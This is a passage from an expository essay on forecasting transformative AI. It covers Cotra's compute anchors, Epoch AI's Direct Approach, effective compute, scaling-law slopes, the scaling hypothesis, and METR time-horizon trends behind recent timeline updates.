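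Commenters also disagreed about the direction of the correction. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had found a way to reach any given level of performance with less compute, which ought to bring advanced AI closer. nostalgebraist agreed that this was true in the real world, but explained why the result makes Cotra's forecast later. She forecasts when there will be a system that takes as much compute to run as a brain, so the number of parameters is fixed in advance, and she doesn't adjust for how much better a system of that size has become. He also noted that she had used a broad range for $\alpha$, with substantial weight on values of 1 and above, so DeepMind's result mattered less than he had first thought.

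### The Direct Approach

Another way to set the threshold is to use the loss itself. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that Cotra's model had too many free variables, spread its estimates over more than 20 orders of magnitude, and made no testable intermediate predictions. Their alternative, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, starts from the idea that if an expert can't tell a model's output from human work, the model must be at least as competent as the humans it imitates.

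They measure this by how much text an expert judge must read before confidently identifying the author as a machine. In their chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from a human grandmaster, the program is hard to identify within a single game, because most games are shorter.

The link to scaling laws is mathematical. A language model's loss $L$ exceeds the irreducible error $E$ by exactly the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge, measured as a change in the logarithm of the odds. A judge who starts at even odds and wants 90% confidence therefore needs about

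$$k \approx s \times \frac{1.76}{L - E}$$

tokens. The constant 1.76 comes from the confidence level, and $s$ is a slowdown factor, because people notice much less than an ideal judge would.

Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* takes the constants for $L$ from Hoffmann and colleagues. With those constants, Chinchilla's loss was about 0.23 above the floor, so an ideal judge would need about eight tokens to tell its text from human text. For transformative AI, Barnett and Besiroglu guessed that $s$ is probably between 10 and 290, and that the judge should need between about 3,000 and 140,000 tokens. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 53 and 21,000. With these values, the formula gives a required loss 0.0045 above the floor, which takes about $5 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP to reach, roughly 80 billion times Chinchilla's compute.

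Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper bound, since a model can be very competent and still be distinguishable from a person. They then combine this bound with estimates of growth in spending, hardware and algorithms to get a date.

The exponent matters much more here than in Cotra's report. With DeepMind's fitted values, the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-0.154}$. If the true exponent were −0.167 and the curve passed through the same point at Chinchilla's scale, the compute requirement would be about one-seventh as large.

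The Direct Approach could not have taken these numbers from Baidu's curves, because it depends on the gap between the loss and its floor, and Baidu never reached the floor on any real task. Where Barnett and Besiroglu introduce scaling laws, they cite Hoffmann and colleagues and several other papers, but not Baidu's. Baidu's paper influenced the Direct Approach at most indirectly, through the later scaling laws.

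### Effective compute

All of these forecasts have to account for better algorithms. They usually do this by multiplying training compute by a factor for algorithmic efficiency and calling the product effective compute. A new technique that reaches the same loss with half the arithmetic doubles effective compute. In the Epoch AI model, transformative AI arrives when effective compute passes the required amount.

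*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, relies on the same quantity. In the model, investment in chips and research adds to a stock of effective compute. The size of that stock determines which tasks AI can do, and automating those tasks produces more output to invest. GATE's account of automation draws on Cotra and on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared computers with brains decades earlier.

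Using a single multiplier is simplest if a better algorithm lowers the whole curve and leaves its slope alone, as Baidu reported for data. Suppose an old design's loss falls as $C^{-b}$ and a new one's as $C^{-b'}$. The old design then needs $m$ times as much compute to match the new one, where

$$m \propto C^{\,b'/b - 1}$$

If the slopes are equal, $m$ is a constant, and a forecaster can measure it on small models with little compute. If they differ, $m$ depends on scale. With $b = 0.050$ and $b' = 0.055$, the new design's advantage quadruples when compute grows by a factor of a million, so a measurement on small models would miss most of it. Epoch AI acknowledges this limitation in *GATE*, which treats algorithmic progress as one-dimensional and does not capture how improvements vary with scale.

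Even Baidu's results don't fully justify a constant multiplier. The finding was about scaling with data, and the slope with compute also depends on how fast the best model size grows. The compute exponents implied by Baidu's character models differ slightly, at −0.050 with Adam and −0.053 with standard gradient descent. If that difference were real and persisted, Adam's advantage in effective compute would fall by about half over a millionfold increase in compute. The difference may just be noise, since the team fitted these exponents over a limited range.

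### Does the slope stay the same?

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Yi Tay, Sharan Narang (formerly of the Baidu team) and colleagues at Google and DeepMind directly tested whether different network designs scale with the same slope. They compared ten designs at different sizes, including the standard Transformer and several variants. The best design at one size was not always the best at another. Parallel lines never cross, so this counts against a slope common to all designs, and against Baidu's advice to choose a design on small datasets and scale up the winner.

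*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains it could explain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed key innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several scales and found that the Transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute, so its advantage grows with scale. Many other innovations made little difference to the slope.

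This doesn't contradict Baidu's nearly equal slopes for text, which came from comparing recurrent networks only with one another.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue for fixed exponents among today's language models. They trace the loss above the floor to three sources: limited training, limited width and limited depth. Training contributes a term that falls as the cube root of training time, because of the function that converts a network's outputs into probabilities. The contributions from width and depth each fall in inverse proportion. At the best shape and the best split between model size and data, these combine to give

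$$L - E \propto C^{-1/6}$$

Data and architecture then affect only the constant in front of the power law. Lowering that constant could still be valuable, since a 10% reduction has the same effect, at any scale, as multiplying compute by $0.9^{-6}$, or almost 1.9. Effective compute can represent this kind of progress.

Liu and Gore found that the formula fitted three families of language models, including Chinchilla's. They estimate the data exponent at one third, between DeepMind's original 0.28 and the later replication's 0.37. The evidence is suggestive, but they call universality a hypothesis that needs more verification, and they left out models with too little training to follow the predicted curve. All three families are Transformers, so the tests don't show whether a different kind of network would have a different slope. Their view also conflicts with Cagnetta and colleagues', who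 derive the exponent from the statistics of the text.

A constant multiplier therefore looks reasonable for most improvements within the Transformer family but unreliable across a change as large as the one from LSTMs to Transformers. Forecasts that span decades have to allow for another such change.

### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from the early 2050s to about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) judged that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and put the range then under discussion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. He looked for the error in Cotra's forecast using John Crox's 2025 review of a related model, which Tom Davidson had published in 2023.

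The structure of Cotra's forecast has held up well. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, and the scaling laws have mostly held. Its strange-looking anchors did little harm to the result because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes it.

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch AI's data. Over five years, the expected rate gives a 600-fold increase and the actual rate a 140,000-fold one. Their forecasts for spending and chip prices were close, although they had ignored the lengthening of training runs. Roughly three-quarters of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms. Cotra had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year,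 but it tripled each year.

Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute six image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network. They found that the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can't optimise directly for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.

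Alexander attributes the miss to the choice of task, since matching AlexNet is easy by modern standards and algorithms have improved much faster on harder problems at the frontier. Differences in slope would produce the same pattern. A new design with a steeper curve would save little compute at AlexNet's accuracy but a lot at frontier scale, so a benchmark fixed in 2012 would understate the savings. The assumption that better algorithms shift the curve without steepening it may therefore have contributed to the error, though nobody has shown how much.

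Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the compute-trends paper, had made a related criticism in 2022. He wrote that Cotra had made her forecast overconfident by entering algorithmic efficiency and the rate at which compute gets cheaper as single values instead of ranges. Her forecast assigned less than 10% probability to dates as early as the median forecast at the time of Alexander's review. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, the resulting date was 2030.

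## Does predictable error mean predictable ability?

A language model's loss is its average error over a very large number of guesses at the next word. Forecasters usually want to know about abilities, such as whether a future model could write a large program or prove a theorem. The scaling hypothesis connects the two. It is the view that simple neural networks become generally intelligent mainly by getting more data, parameters and compute.

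### Gwern's argument from GPT-3

The best-known statement of the hypothesis is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but a similar design. Its loss stayed on the trend from smaller models, although Gwern had suspected that the curve was starting to bend. He was more impressed that GPT-3 could often do an unfamiliar task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training. He inferred that scale had produced this ability and that more scale would produce others.

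Gwern's case for scaling does not depend on the Baidu paper. His charts of falling loss come from Kaplan and colleagues and from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. He mentions Baidu's work once, as "the early scaling paper", in a passage about whether Chinese companies might compete with OpenAI. He uses it there as evidence that Baidu sometimes does important research.

Gwern also overstated how far the loss had fallen. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it. But the GPT-2 figure is in bits and the GPT-3 figure is in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, and the real drop was about a quarter. Halving the loss takes almost two million times the compute under the formula he used for GPT-3, $L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$. The correction makes the link between loss and ability look looser, because a modest fall in loss came with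 a large change in what the model could do.

In a footnote, Gwern used the same formula to estimate a rough timeline. He guessed that human loss would be half of GPT-3's, which a model could reach with 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If compute doubled every 3.4 months, a model would get there in 2027. He called the extrapolation irresponsible, and the formula omits irreducible error. Compute has grown much more slowly than he assumed, but effective compute has come close, doubling about every 3.5 months according to Epoch AI's figures.

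### A weak claim and a strong one

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that people use the same name for two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's error on held-out data falls as a power law of training compute. The strong one is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. (Gwern uses these adjectives differently. His "weak scaling hypothesis" is the view, which he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the components of an intelligent system one by one.)

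The weak claim is easy to test, because it is false if loss stops falling as compute grows. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the strong claim can't be tested as it stands, because it doesn't say which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model lacks some ability, a proponent can always say an even larger one will have it.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite the Baidu paper for the first scaling laws, and report that loss follows a power law in compute with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. Those are Baidu's exponents for data, and converting them to compute with Baidu's model-size exponents gives roughly −0.04 and −0.22. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin later restate the weak hypothesis with an exponent between −0.1 and −0.35. OpenAI's compute exponent was −0.050, so on a literal reading the hypothesis had already failed in 2020. Dropping the range solves the problem, and their main argument doesn't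 need the range.

Baidu's curves are good evidence for a version of the weak claim with data in place of compute. They also go slightly further, because several of the measures were scores on useful tasks, such as the share of photographs a network labelled wrongly. On ImageNet, both this share and the cross-entropy followed power laws, so either one would have predicted the other. But the team tested each network only on the task it had trained for, while the strong claim is about abilities a network picks up without being trained for them, such as arithmetic in a translation model.

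Some sudden abilities may be artefacts of scoring. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe a 2023 study by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that jumps in the arithmetic scores of GPT models disappeared when they gave credit for partly correct answers. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises steadily from 70% to 80% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 11% to 35%. Forecasters can extrapolate $p$ and convert it into a share of correct answers, but they need to know how many digits the answer has. For a task like planning a research project, nobody knows the equivalent number.

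The best reply from the scaling side is what Gwern calls the pretraining thesis, which explains why lower loss should bring understanding. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common cuts this to about 5 bits, and learning words cuts it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. People achieve about 0.7, which Baidu's 2019 follow-up set as the target for its character models. As a model nears that figure, it has already learned the easy patterns and trails people only on harder material, such as remembering which characters in a story are dead or knowing that ice cream doesn't melt in a freezer. Such mistakes are rare, so they hardly affect the average loss. For example, always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

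On this view, small improvements late in training can matter more than large ones early on. Gwern found some support in image classifiers, where larger models kept getting better at transferring what they had learned to other tasks after their scores on the original task had nearly levelled off. Baidu's method would not have detected this, because Baidu scored networks only on the original task.

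The thesis is persuasive about the endpoint, because a model that predicts text as well as people do would have to handle most of what people write about. But the thesis doesn't establish the order in which abilities arrive, or show that an affordable amount of training is enough. Before GPT-3, Gwern himself had found the argument too much like a magic trick, and worried that a model might use all its capacity on surface patterns. He said that he didn't know what larger models would learn, and didn't know of anyone who did. He challenged sceptics to name the task and the number that would change their minds, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask much the same of scaling's supporters.

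### Predicting test scores from loss

A forecaster who wants to get from loss to ability can fit a curve between them. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which gives accuracy $y$ on a test as a function of average loss $L$:

$$y = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

With $k$ negative, accuracy starts near $b$ (usually the score from guessing), rises as the loss falls, and levels off at $a + b$.

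Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted these curves for 66 tests using the true loss at every later point in training, which no real forecaster has. The curves still missed by an average of 3.56 percentage points of accuracy. The team's own predictor, a small neural network trained on 144 earlier training runs, missed by 1.99 points. It used the test scores from the first fifth of a run to predict the rest. It also used the probability that the model gave to each of 256,000 words, whereas the logistic curves use only an average.

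Another version of the predictor used only early test scores, not loss. It beat the logistic curves on nine of the ten tests and groups of tests that Hu and colleagues report separately. Adding the average loss made it worse on eight of the ten. A test's early scores were therefore usually more useful for prediction than exact knowledge of the average loss, although the comparison isn't entirely even because the logistic curves can't adjust to a run's early scores.

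Some abilities remained hard to predict. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the full predictor's average error was 0.5 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it was 5.3, not much better than the 7.0 from always guessing the average BoolQ score. The logistic curves did about four times worse on models with unfamiliar designs and training data than on repeats of familiar runs. All the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and each forecast stayed within a single training run, which is easier than forecasting the next generation of models.

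Another approach is to let the curve bend. In 2022, Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed "broken" neural scaling laws, which join several power laws smoothly. Leaving out the irreducible error, a curve with one bend can have the form

$$y = b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x^{c_1}}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-f}$$

where $x$ is a resource, such as data, and $y$ is the error. While $x^{c_1}$ is much smaller than $d$, the slope on logarithmic axes is $-c_0$. Far beyond that point it is $-(c_0 + c_1)$, and $f$ controls how gradual the change is. If $c_0$ is near zero, the error stays flat for a long time and then drops, as it would for an ability that appears late.

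Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extended this to several resources at once. They fitted their formula to smaller runs, used it to predict larger ones, and compared the results with those of other formulas. It was the most accurate on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. For Transformers on a collection of common-sense tests, its typical error was about 1.3%, compared with 4.5% for the three-term formula that Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced.

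Caballero and colleagues also looked for the limits of prediction, using a puzzle in which a network is given 40 bits and must work out whether four hidden positions contain an odd number of ones. The network makes no visible progress for several hundred training steps, and then its error falls. The formula can predict the fall only if some of the runs used for fitting lie close to the bend in the curve. They confirmed this with a noise-free simulation, so repeating small experiments many times doesn't remove the limit. Baidu's image classifiers were a simple case of the same problem, because their near-chance results on the smallest datasets would not have revealed the power law that followed.

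### Forecasting from abilities measured over time

Many forecasters in late 2026 extrapolate abilities directly, without using the loss. Their most common measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined it as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take skilled people an hour, however long the model itself takes.

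Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in another year.

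The tasks are mostly in software, and METR can check the answers. Models did worse when the work required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A forecaster who extends the trend to scientific research in general therefore has to assume that progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

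The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers. Time horizons thus had the role that the brain had in Cotra's report. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in this approach. Nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is, and people disagree about whether horizons should grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases. The group therefore added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

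Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November.

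All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human ones. They used several methods:

| What they extrapolated | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
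| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up in software research for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

None of these methods starts from a loss curve. They also aren't independent of one another, because several use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

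Recent experience gives some reason to take forecasts of fast AI progress seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

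"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. Epoch AI reported on a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. That median was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later. The *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%.

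### A trend in time is not a law in resources

Todd said his worst misses came from uncertainty about whether a recent speedup would last. Progress had accelerated in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. A trend over calendar time doesn't explain why progress is steady, so it gives little help in judging whether a faster rate will last.

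Kaplan's law predicts the loss from a given amount of compute, whether a company uses it this year or in ten years, so it can't give a date without a separate forecast of spending and chips. METR's trend gives a date directly, but that date holds only if everything driving the trend continues, including investment, better algorithms and new training methods.

Suppose the time horizon $H$ grows as a power $k$ of effective compute, and effective compute multiplies by $g$ each year. After $t$ years,

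$$H(t) = H_0\, g^{kt}$$

A plot of $H$ against time shows the annual growth factor $g^k$, but not $g$ and $k$ separately. If $g$ is 10.7, as in Epoch AI's data, a tenfold annual rise in the horizon implies that $k$ is about 0.97. With the same $k$, if effective compute grew only 3.6-fold a year, the rate that Cotra and Davidson had expected, the horizon would double every 6.7 months instead of every 3.6 months. These figures are illustrative, because the growth rates cover different years and nobody has established that the relation is a power law.

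The speed-up at Anthropic is a problem for both approaches. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that a composite test score rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR's central estimate was a 1.9-fold acceleration, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, though the public report omits the evidence. If METR is right, a forecaster who extended the old trend would have underestimated progress, and so would one who knew exactly how much compute Anthropic would use but assumed that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate.

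Compute could still limit progress later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but he is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some better algorithms may help only in larger training runs, as the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs suggests. If so, algorithmic progress would slow when compute stopped growing, and a trend measured while both were rising would not predict the slowdown.

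The vertical axis is also a problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about exponential progress need a scale with equal steps of improvement, like the degrees on a thermometer, and that no measure of AI capability has one. Going from one hour to two on METR's plot may be a larger or smaller advance than going from 100 hours to 200. Loss has well-defined units, but equal falls in loss can bring very different gains in ability. METR's hours are closer to what employers and governments care about, but they don't show what would happen to progress if governments capped training compute.
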